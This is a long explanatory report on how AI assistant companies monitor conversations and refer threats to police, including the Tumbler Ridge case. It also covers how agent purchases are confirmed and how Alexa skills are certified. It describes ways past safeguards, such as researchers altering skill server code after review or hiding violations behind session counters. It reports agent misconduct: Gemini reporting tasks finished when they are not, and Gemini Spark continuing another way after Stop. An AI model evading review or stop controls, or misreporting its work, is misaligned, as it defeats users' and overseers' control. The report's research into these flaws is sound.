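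Fixed categories make it easy to follow changes over time. For example, messages unrelated to work rose from about half of the total in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent a year later. The drawback is that fixed categories hide unexpected uses under "other" or in the closest category, even when the fit is poor.

Since the researchers could not check the labels against private messages, they tested the model on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model agreed well with human annotators on whether a message was about work. It did only slightly better than chance at matching their judgments of whether the user seemed satisfied, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another on this. A company can therefore use this method with some confidence to count topics, but not to count satisfied users.

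Anthropic and OpenAI have both continued this kind of analysis. Anthropic uses Clio's approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people give Claude, and in January 2026 it added estimates of whether Claude had succeeded. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. It found that in nearly half of conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI presented this as a sign that the reminders work, but without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many users would have stopped anyway.

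Summaries can also reveal mistakes in other monitoring. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the alerts from its safety classifiers, it found that the classifiers had flagged harmless conversations about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A group of such alerts points to a fault that engineers can fix, even though an analyst might dismiss a single one as a fluke.

### From an alert to the police

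If someone tells ChatGPT in detail how they would like to hurt a former colleague, OpenAI's detection software may flag the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this software, which includes classifiers, language models that reason through a case, and lists of blocked terms. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses how high that score must be to trigger an alert, much as an Echo compares sounds with a threshold for its wake word.

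A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. Project Lily's contractors, who mostly rate style, do separate work. The reviewer may dismiss the alert, for example because the user is a novelist working on a thriller, or may find that the user broke the rules. In serious cases OpenAI closes the account and tries to prevent the person from opening new ones. It may also ban their other accounts. The user can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company "may" notify the user of its reasons, but it does not promise to.

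If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world violence, the case goes to a more detailed investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult judgments. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reported testimony from Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls. He said that experts on the company's legal team make these decisions.

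A 25-year-old man wrote to ChatGPT about abducting and killing his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which cited the German newspaper Bild. The software flagged his messages, an employee read them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court sentenced him to eight years of probation and banned him from contacting her or owning firearms.

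Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* described a policy in 2025 under which ChatGPT directed suicidal users to professional help and OpenAI did not contact the police. If a teenager has a linked account, OpenAI may alert the parents when its software and reviewers detect acute distress. It gives the parents only the information they need to help, and they can't read the conversations.

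Some newer safeguards act without waiting for a reviewer. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence. OpenAI may also pause an account after several such chats. A pause is easier to reverse than a ban or a police visit, so a mistake does less damage.

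Software can detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of the known images. A match is strong evidence of what the file contains, but fingerprints can't establish whether someone means a threat. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house, for the first half of 2026. By comparison, OpenAI referred a little over 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities in the third quarter. On November 16 it also released a new detection tool, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

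Google and Anthropic also reserve the right to review chats for safety. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allowed it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years. A mistaken flag can therefore leave a record for years, even if nothing else happens to the user.

### Why most alerts are false

Dangerous conversations are rare, so most of the conversations that even an accurate classifier flags may be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about eleven false alarms for every dangerous conversation it catches.

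Put as a probability, the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is

(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 percent, although the classifier handles 99.9 percent of harmless conversations correctly. If danger were rarer, the ratio would be much worse. With one dangerous conversation in ten million, the same classifier would raise about 11,000 false alarms for each true one.

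ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). If each had just one conversation a week, the classifier in the example would flag about 870,000 of them. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take around 1,800 full-time reviewers, and the classifier would still miss about 8,000 dangerous conversations every week.

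Human review makes the alerts more reliable but also misses some dangerous conversations. If reviewers recognize 90 percent of the dangerous conversations flagged and wrongly confirm 2 percent of the harmless ones, the 1,090 alerts shrink to about 81 true cases and 20 false ones, so about four out of five are real. But the software and the reviewers together miss 19 of the 100 dangerous conversations, up from 10 with the software alone.

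A company could instead lower the classifier's threshold. Suppose this raised the share of dangerous conversations it catches from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of harmless ones it flags from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. For every million conversations, the classifier would catch five more dangerous ones and flag 4,000 more harmless ones, so reviewers would read 800 more harmless conversations for each additional dangerous one.

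Frequent users are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If every harmless conversation has an independent 0.1 percent chance of triggering an alert, someone who has 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of at least one alert. In practice, false alarms would fall unevenly, since a crime writer's conversations are far more likely to trigger a classifier than requests for recipes. Smart speakers add another source of error, because a device that wakes by mistake during a crime drama could process a scripted death threat as a user's request.

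A company learns about false alarms when its reviewers check the alerts, but it learns about missed dangers only if someone also checks conversations that the software did not flag. In the example, only about one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, so a random check of 1,000 would almost certainly find none. Companies and outsiders can more easily test the software with invented conversations.

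Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers. The Indian Express reported that the group created more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The test was too small to show how often the alerts fail, but it is evidence that they can fail in the situations they exist for.

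### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Two were members of her family. The others were five children and an adult at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had examined her conversations eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". At the time, its test was whether a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT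 maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

The public learned of this only after the attack, from The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that the messages described scenarios of gun violence and that some employees had considered alerting the authorities (summarized in Lethbridge Herald, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*, 2026).

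Victims and witnesses make a more serious allegation in their lawsuits. They claim that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that the reviewers had concluded she posed a credible risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive named in the suits was involved in the decision, and called it "completely untrue" that those responsible do not prioritize safety. The statements The Straits Times quoted do not address whether the safety team recommended a referral.

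Closing the account didn't stop her from using ChatGPT, because she had a second one. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) found that she repeatedly discussed weapons and fantasies of mass shootings between June 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI has a system for recognizing banned users who return, but O’Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. In the letter, OpenAI does not explain why it didn't find the account through the conversations, which resembled what had triggered the first alert, but it promises to review its thresholds for detecting violence regularly.

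O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for referrals "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer them. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to people it had already banned if it had made the change before the attack.

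Solomon later asked for something similar. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Canadian police. Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to the company's protocols by April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

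OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who come back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW (2026) reported. The province asked to see the conversations, but the company has still not shown them, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

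### Missed threats and intrusion on users

British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know what the police would have found or done, but a call would have given them a chance to act. More sensitive software would have made no difference in June 2025, because the existing software had found the account and people had read the conversations. The weak points were the criteria for calling the police and the failure to recognize the same person on a second account. Improving either would affect far fewer innocent users than making the software more sensitive for everyone.

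Referrals can still do harm. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, described a case in Brazil that began with information from OpenAI. Police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt, but spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether he or the chatbot had first raised the subject of violence.

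Frequent reporting could also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some who would have accepted help. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argued that companies should be more open about how they handle such cases rather than report more of them to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, pointed out that proposals to restrict access to chatbots would leave open what a company must do once its software detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age. The two positions are compatible, since a law could set a narrow standard for referrals and require companies to publish how they apply it.

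In November 2025, OpenAI announced plans for encryption that would keep conversations inaccessible even to the company. Fully automated software would look for danger, and only serious cases could reach a small team of human reviewers. Most users' conversations would stay private from reviewers, but dangerous conversations the software missed would be harder to find, because nobody could sample the ones it had passed as safe. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has the same drawback for Siri.

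Outsiders can't yet judge whether OpenAI has struck a reasonable balance. As Rijo pointed out, the company did not say how many of its 200 or so referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including these figures. The most useful figures would be the share of referrals the police found credible, the number of banned users it reinstated on appeal, and the results of any random checks on conversations the software did not flag.

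## How actions and third-party apps are checked

A transcript is often enough to judge an assistant's answer, but not to tell whether it completed an action. If Alexa tells someone that their table is booked when the restaurant has no booking, a reviewer or safety classifier that reads only the conversation would not detect the error.

To check an action, a company needs to know what the user asked for, what permission the assistant relied on, what command it sent and what happened next. Each of these can go wrong separately. When someone says "unlock the front door", the transcript may be accurate, but the speaker may be a visitor who isn't allowed to open it. The assistant may send the command to the wrong lock, or the right lock may have a flat battery. Mistaken actions are also harder to repair than wrong answers, which a company can correct. An email can't be unsent, and relocking a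 door doesn't help if a burglar is already inside.

### One purchase through Alexa+

Suppose a customer asks Alexa+ to buy a $120 pair of headphones from a shop other than Amazon. The shop connects to Alexa+ through an add-on, the newer counterpart of a skill. The add-on gives Alexa+ a list of tools, which are operations such as searching or paying that the shop's own server carries out.

Under Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, updated in July 2026, an Alexa add-on must show a permission prompt before its first use that explains what data it will receive. To pay with a card saved at Amazon, the customer also grants access by scanning a code or answering a notification in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+*. The customer can later withdraw an add-on's permissions in the same app, according to Amazon's *Permissions*.

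Next, the customer must confirm the purchase. Amazon's *Functional Requirements* require the shop to give the base price, taxes, fees and total first. On a speaker without a screen, the add-on must read back the key details and wait for an explicit "yes". Because the headphones cost more than $100, the customer must also give a four-digit voice code, and the shop must confirm the purchase in writing. The rules for older skills were looser. In September 2025, Amazon's *Requirements for Skills that Allow Purchases* told developers selling goods at that price only to offer customers a voice code.

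Alexa+ then creates a ChargePermissionId, a token that gives permission to charge the chosen card, and sends it to the shop's checkout. The shop's server uses the token to start the charge through Amazon Pay. At that point, the add-on must compare the amount with the price it quoted and refuse the payment if they differ. Amazon says it does not initiate the charge and is not the merchant of record, the business that formally makes the sale.

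After a purchase through Alexa+, Amazon has records of the request, the permission and the command, while the shop has records of the order and the delivery. If a customer receives two pairs of headphones instead of one, Amazon can look up what Alexa+ sent, but it needs the shop to confirm what it received and packed. Amazon requires completed transactions to appear accurately in both systems. The shop must also send the customer a receipt, which gives the customer a record that doesn't depend on Alexa's history.

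Faults are most troublesome after a command is sent but before its result comes back. If the connection fails just after Alexa+ calls the checkout, the order may or may not have gone through, and trying again could place a second order. Engineers usually give each purchase a unique number so that the server can detect a repeated command and avoid charging twice. Amazon requires add-ons to prevent duplicates but lets developers choose the method.

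How a customer reverses a purchase depends on the seller. Amazon's rules say that shopping add-ons must let customers cancel and must explain how to get a refund. But Amazon's undated help page *About Food Ordering with Alexa+* says that Alexa can't cancel an order after the customer places it, so the customer has to contact the delivery service. Another Amazon help page, *About Ticketing with Alexa+*, sends customers to the ticket seller for cancellations and refunds.

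### What users can confirm, inspect and undo

Gemini can act in several ways, and each leaves a different record. Users can buy from selected merchants through Gemini with Google Pay (Google, *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*). Auto browse in Chrome operates websites on the user's behalf (Google, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). On some Android phones, Gemini can also operate apps (Google, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*).

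| | Alexa+ add-ons | Gemini with Google Pay | Gemini in Chrome | Gemini in Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Customer agrees to the full price, with a voice code for shop purchases over $100 | User reviews the order and selects the payment button | User approves a plan, and may have to confirm or complete sensitive steps | User completes the final step, such as placing the order |
| Inspect | Order status from Alexa and a receipt from the seller | A "My orders" page with status, total and payment method | The open tab, the chat, and marked entries in Chrome's history | A live view of the virtual phone that Gemini is operating |
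| Undo | Through the add-on or the seller, depending on the service | Through the merchant | User can stop or take over an unfinished task | User can stop or take over an unfinished task |

These histories record actions but don't control them. Deleting an order from "My orders" removes only the entry, and the merchant will still ship the goods. The page also may not show whether a purchase went through. If Gemini reports an error and the order isn't listed, Google advises waiting for an email from the merchant. If none comes, the merchant never received the order.

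Chrome's confirmations for sensitive sites are more dependable than those for purchases and messages. Before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, the browser checks the address against a fixed list, according to 9to5Google. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", so the pause depends on the agent recognizing that the next click matters. Google warns that Gemini may buy something without permission. It also warns that Gemini may report that a task is finished when it isn't, which makes Gemini's own account poor evidence of the result.

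Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and says that watching the task is the most important protection. That is reasonable for one restaurant booking, but subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can request up to 200 such tasks a day, and watching each for one minute would take more than three hours. Gemini Agent, another Google feature for longer jobs, has a "Confirm all" button beside the individual confirmation buttons, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. A user who presses it approves every step, perhaps without reading any.

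Gemini Spark is an agent that can keep working after the user closes the computer. It can use Chrome on the user's machine or a separate browser on Google's servers. If the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, Spark may try to continue another way, such as through the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different stop button in Spark's own text box.

The companies disclose some limits on what their systems and staff can see. When a customer pays with a card saved with the shop, Alexa+ gets details such as the card's brand and last four digits, but not the full number. Google's password manager can sign in to a site without giving Gemini the password. But when users share a chat in which Gemini Agent used a remote browser, the shared chat includes Google's screenshots of what the agent did there. Google evidently records at least some actions as images,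 which could help a reviewer with access to them find a wrong click that the chat doesn't mention.

### Purchases and messages that nobody intended

The best-known accident involved a family in Portland, Oregon, whose Echo recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) cite it in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* as an example of the risks of voice assistants. Amazon explained in 2018 that the Echo had misheard background talk as its wake word, then as a request to send a message, then as a contact's name, and finally as "right" when Alexa asked whether it had the correct person. By this account, a log of the exchange would show that Alexa asked for confirmation and got a positive answer, but it could not show whether anyone had meant to give one.

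Other accidents begin with a request that the assistant understood correctly. A journalist at Tom's Guide described how their children had bought an "extreme fart extension" for Alexa by voice. A log might show that someone asked for the product, but the parent needs to know who asked and whether they were allowed to. Amazon lets customers restrict purchases to recognized voices, but its *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* lists skills, e-books and some other digital products as exceptions, so the restriction might not have stopped the children. Amazon Pay, one of the ways Alexa+ add-ons take payment, is also an exception. Requiring a voice code or turning off voice purchasing would have been safer.

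In another case, Alexa+ spoiled a child's birthday surprise. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday* concluded that the assistant had done what it was supposed to do, and advised readers to stop Alexa from naming products in shopping notifications. A search for failed commands would miss an incident like this, because the notification worked but the household had not realized what it would reveal, or to whom.

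Customers approve automatic purchases days or weeks before they happen. Alexa+ can buy a product when it reaches a price the customer has chosen, and ConsumerAffairs warned of overspending and duplicate purchases in *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products*. To settle a complaint about one of these orders, Amazon would need the customer's original instruction, including any price limit, because there may be no conversation on the day of the purchase.

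An account history can also be inaccurate. Dubois and colleagues found nearly all false wakes recorded in users' account histories, but Cheng and colleagues noticed that some replies listed in the Alexa app differed from what the device had said, and reported this to Amazon as a bug. In their survey of 101 Alexa users, 45 percent said they checked the app's activity page at least half the time, so an inaccurate entry could mislead many users.

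### What certification can and cannot test

Amazon has to certify a skill before customers can use it. According to Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your Skill*, the review covers policy, security, functions and the spoken interface, and developers should allow at least five business days. Reviewers test, for example, whether the skill matches its description and whether its server rejects requests that don't come from Amazon, according to *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021).

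A skill is hard to check because Amazon may hold only part of it. Amazon has the interaction model, which lists the kinds of request the skill accepts and sample phrases for each, but the code that decides the skill's replies can run on the developer's server. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, argue that reviewers who can't see this code can only check the skill by talking to it. Many requests make sense only after others. A taxi skill, for instance, may accept an order only once the user has given an address, so a tester who tries each request separately will miss parts of the conversation. Automated testing tools must also be able to answer the skill's questions, which is difficult if the skill is a quiz.

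A developer can also change a skill's code after the review. A change to the interaction model requires a new certification, but a change on the server did not when Lentzsch and colleagues studied the process. They demonstrated this with a trip planner whose interaction model included a request type that could capture a phone number, though the skill never asked for one during the review. After Amazon approved it, the researchers changed the server code so that the skill offered to text users their itinerary and asked for their number. Amazon saw no change because the skill still used the approved interaction model.

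This trick needs preparation because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, Alexa passes on a user's words only if they match something in the interaction model. A developer who wants to collect addresses later therefore has to include a suitable slot, a placeholder for a type of information, from the start. An attentive reviewer might ask why a children's story needs a slot for street names, but when Cheng and colleagues submitted a children's skill with such a slot, Amazon certified it.

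### The tests of 2019 and 2020

That skill was part of a larger experiment. Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng and colleagues submitted 234 skills to Amazon and 381 "actions", Google's name for skills, to Google. They designed each one to break one of 55 rules. The violations included using a trademarked logo, promoting hate speech and collecting children's names.

| | Submitted | Certified |
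|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general skills | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, children's skills | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general actions | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's actions | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon's 100 percent approval rate includes resubmitted skills. Amazon approved 193 of the skills, or 82 percent, on the first attempt and rejected 41, mostly over missing privacy policies. The researchers added a counter to the rejected skills so that the forbidden content appeared only after several sessions, for example from the fifth one on. Thirty-eight passed on the second attempt and the other three later. The same method failed to get 233 of the actions past Google.

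Most of the skills were easy to catch. They typically gave one reply and ended, and the story skills asked for personal information in their first sentence. But testers normally heard fewer than three replies. If a skill chooses at random among ten facts and one breaks the rules, a tester who opens it twice has a 19 percent chance of hearing that fact. With the counter, the chance is zero unless the tester keeps going. Some reviewers missed violations even in the first reply, and others typed full names into a children's skill that was not allowed to collect them, then approved it. One account submitted 20 rule-breaking skills in ten minutes, and Amazon certified them all the same day.

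Developers' control of their own servers can't be the whole explanation, because 203 of the 234 skills used hosting that Amazon provides for Alexa. Seymour and colleagues recommend moving all skills to such hosting so that the platform can detect changes and require a new review. The experiment suggests that this would help only if a person or software then examined the code.

The researchers removed the forbidden content once a skill had passed, and usage data indicated that no customers had heard it. Amazon said it had added more certification checks. Google said it would keep improving its processes, paid the researchers a reward, and removed a feature that let actions capture any kind of speech.

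### What researchers found in the skill stores

An experiment like this measures what reviewers let through, but not how many developers break the rules. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills that Amazon offered in July 2020. They chose skills with poor ratings or with a privacy policy, which suggested that the skill might collect data. They found 31 (4 percent) that broke the rules, including 18 that might have been collecting personal information, and another 34 that didn't work. The rate of violations among all of Amazon's children's skills is probably lower, because they chose skills that seemed more likely to have problems. Among Google's 114 children's actions, they found one violation.

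A larger survey used SkillExplorer, a program that holds conversations with skills automatically. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, it tested 28,904 Amazon skills and 1,897 Google actions, and more than 1,000 of them asked for personal information in ways that broke the platforms' rules.

Lentzsch and colleagues collected the store pages of 90,194 different skills from seven countries in January 2020. About 24 percent of the listings linked to a privacy policy, which Amazon required only for skills that handle personal data. But among skills that asked for access to such data, about 23 percent had policies that did not fully cover it. Developer names were also unreliable. The researchers published skills under the names of Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, although a reviewer stopped them from using Philips.

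The survey also found 9,948 skills in the US store that shared a spoken name with at least one other. A request for "space facts" could lead to any of 81 skills. Unless the log records which skill Alexa chose, nobody can tell afterwards which developer received the user's answers. Shared names made it possible to imitate another company's skill, but the survey found no substantial abuse of that kind. Many of the similar names came from developers copying their own skills to attract more users.

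Other evidence is more favorable to Amazon. The tool presented in *SkillScanner* (2023) examined the code of 93 published skills and found 14 that lacked a privacy policy or had an invalid name, but the versions in the store had corrected these faults, possibly because Amazon had rejected the originals. *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* notes that Amazon also checks skills after publication, especially those for children, and that bad reviews make Amazon more likely to find a problem.

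User reviews can alert a company to a skill that has changed. *Examining User Reviews of Conversational Systems* (Atefi, Truelove and colleagues, 2020) covered 100,252 reviews of 2,817 skills. Regressions, where something had got worse, were among the most common complaints. Smart home skills, which control things like lights and locks, received one star in 45 percent of their reviews, compared with 13 percent for all other skills. But 87 percent of skills had fewer than 50 reviews, so a harmful change to an obscure one could go unreported. Problems may also go unfixed after they are reported. Seymour and colleagues mention a skill called "Praise Me" that was still asking for personal data, and linking to a pornographic site in place of a privacy policy, more than two years after researchers had told Amazon about it.

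### The rules for add-ons in 2026

Amazon's rules for Alexa+ add-ons address several of these weaknesses. An add-on may not target children or collect private personal information by voice. Amazon also rejects add-ons with input fields unrelated to the add-on's purpose. If reviewers enforce this, a trip planner could no longer include an unexplained slot for phone numbers to use later.

The rules also cover later changes to add-ons. Many add-ons use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Amazon's *MCP requirements for Alexa+* require developers to redeploy an add-on whenever they modify its tools, and Alexa+ updates its information about the tools only then. A developer therefore can't add a new tool unnoticed. But the tools run on the developer's server, so someone could change what an existing tool does, such as how it calculates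 a delivery fee, without changing its description. The required comparison between the quoted and charged amounts wouldn't catch an inflated fee that appears in both.

Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* describes two ways to suppress a published add-on that falls below the standards. Amazon can remove it from the store but leave it certified or, more strictly, return it to development and require a new review. The document, updated in July 2026, called the evaluation criteria preliminary and gave no schedule for checking live add-ons. Researchers could test the system much as Cheng and colleagues did, by changing a harmless add-on's server after approval and measuring how long Amazon takes to notice.

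## How companies set and correct what an assistant says

When a check finds a bad reply, a company can change future replies by writing answers by hand, blocking a topic or source, giving the model new instructions, filtering its output, or retraining it. Writing answers by hand lets the company choose the exact words, but only for questions that staff thought of. Retraining affects every reply in ways nobody can predict precisely. The table lists these methods from most to least exact.

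| Means | What it controls | How fast it works | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written answer | The wording of replies to listed questions | Within hours | Similar questions get different treatment |
| Blocked topic or source | Whether the assistant answers, and what it draws on | Hours to a day or so | Harmless questions go unanswered |
| Instructions to the model | General behaviour | From the next reply | Unrelated replies change too |
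| Filter on output | Whether a reply reaches the user | At once, if the filter already exists | Delay, and good replies withheld |
| Training on rated replies | The tendencies behind all replies | Weeks or months | Habits spread to places nobody intended |

Companies often combine these, using a quick one to limit the damage while engineers work on a slower one.

### Hand-written answers

Apple rewrote what Siri said about feminism and the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. When asked whether it was a feminist, Siri used to apologize vaguely for not knowing. Its new reply was "I believe that all voices are created equal and worth equal respect", according to a Fox News summary of internal documents that a contractor leaked to the Guardian. Apple told its staff that Siri should respond to such subjects by declining to engage, deflecting the question or giving information, and should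 never say "feminism". Thalen, a journalist at the Daily Dot, noted that Siri's answer to a sexual insult changed from a coy line about blushing to "I won't respond to that".

The documents date from June 2018, according to Engadget's *Apple rewrote Siri to dodge questions about feminism and #MeToo* (2019), so the public learned of the policy 15 months later, and only through a leak. Apple did not explain what prompted the rewrite or how long it took.

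A company that writes replies by hand controls their wording completely, but only for questions someone anticipates. Amazon failed to anticipate one in 2024. On September 3, a video on the social network X showed a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump, and Alexa declined to promote a candidate. When she asked about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris a strong candidate and gave reasons to vote for her.

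Amazon representatives later told congressional staff why Alexa's answers about the candidates differed. According to a person familiar with that briefing, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, Amazon's staff had written refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden but not Harris, because so few people asked about her. Between July 21, when Harris entered the race, and September 2, users asked Alexa 14,000 times for reasons to vote for Trump and 225 times for reasons to vote for Harris.

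That is about five requests a day for Harris. Even if Alexa handled only ten million requests an hour, they made up roughly one request in 45 million, so a random sample for human review would almost certainly have missed them. Working through the most common requests first is sensible for song titles but works badly for political refusals, because refusing to promote one candidate is fair only if the assistant also refuses to promote the others. An employee could have found the inconsistency in a minute by asking the same question with each candidate's name.

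The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) traced the pro-Harris answer to "Info LLM", a component that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. It reduced errors on political questions at first, but it also let Alexa produce a fluent case for a candidate where Amazon had no refusal in place. Other devices, including the Echo Show, gave useless answers that favoured no candidate. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* described one that answered the Harris question by saying it didn't know who would win in Alaska.

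Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video being posted and added a refusal for Harris within two hours, according to the person who described the briefing. Finding the cause took longer. Meanwhile, employees saw another post in which Alexa answered "Why should I not vote for Donald Trump?" with several reasons, and they blocked that answer too. Amazon then checked its system and wrote refusals for all the candidates and some other election questions.

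### Blocked topics and sources

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it told her to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted a screenshot on December 26, according to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station. Alexa had reportedly taken the dare from an article that warned against such dares, but it left out the warning (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child*, 2021).

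Banning the source would therefore have removed an accurate article. Amazon said only that it had acted swiftly once it knew of the error, but Alexa's later responses suggest a broader block on requests for a challenge. Livdahl wrote on December 27 that asking for one no longer worked. When The Verge (2021) tried the next day, Alexa either gave no response or chose from a very limited pool. The fix took about a day and apparently also kept children from getting harmless challenges for a while.

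In other cases the error comes from the assistant's source, and the company has to replace that source as well as remove it. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* described an error that came to light in October 2023. Amazon called it a bug, said it had fixed it quickly, and named Reuters and Ballotpedia among the sources it trusts for election information. Yet in June 2024, The Washington Post found that Alexa still had trouble answering who had won in 2020 and offered old polling data instead.

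A company can avoid such mistakes by blocking the whole subject, as Google and Microsoft did when they stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. But a ban this wide can also stop the assistant from answering simple questions, such as when the polls close.

Blocking sources can also slant answers. Elon Musk's company xAI let users read the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, and in February 2025 they found a new instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk had not been involved and that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

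### Instructions sent with every conversation

The text those users read was a system prompt, a set of instructions that a company sends to the model along with each conversation. The company can change it without retraining the model, so the new behaviour can start with the next reply. In January 2026 OpenAI used a new system prompt to make its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

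Changing the instructions is fast but imprecise. A model's reply also depends on the user's words and everything the model learned in training, so a line about one subject can affect replies about others. On May 14, 2025, for example, Grok responded to questions about a baseball player's statistics and a picture of a dog with lectures about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Grok would apologize for going off topic and then return to it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

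xAI explained that someone had changed the instructions at about 3:15 that morning, without authorization, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The replies continued for a few hours, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported, and xAI restored the earlier text. The company already had a review process for such changes, but the employee had got around it, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter reviews, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of all its system prompts.

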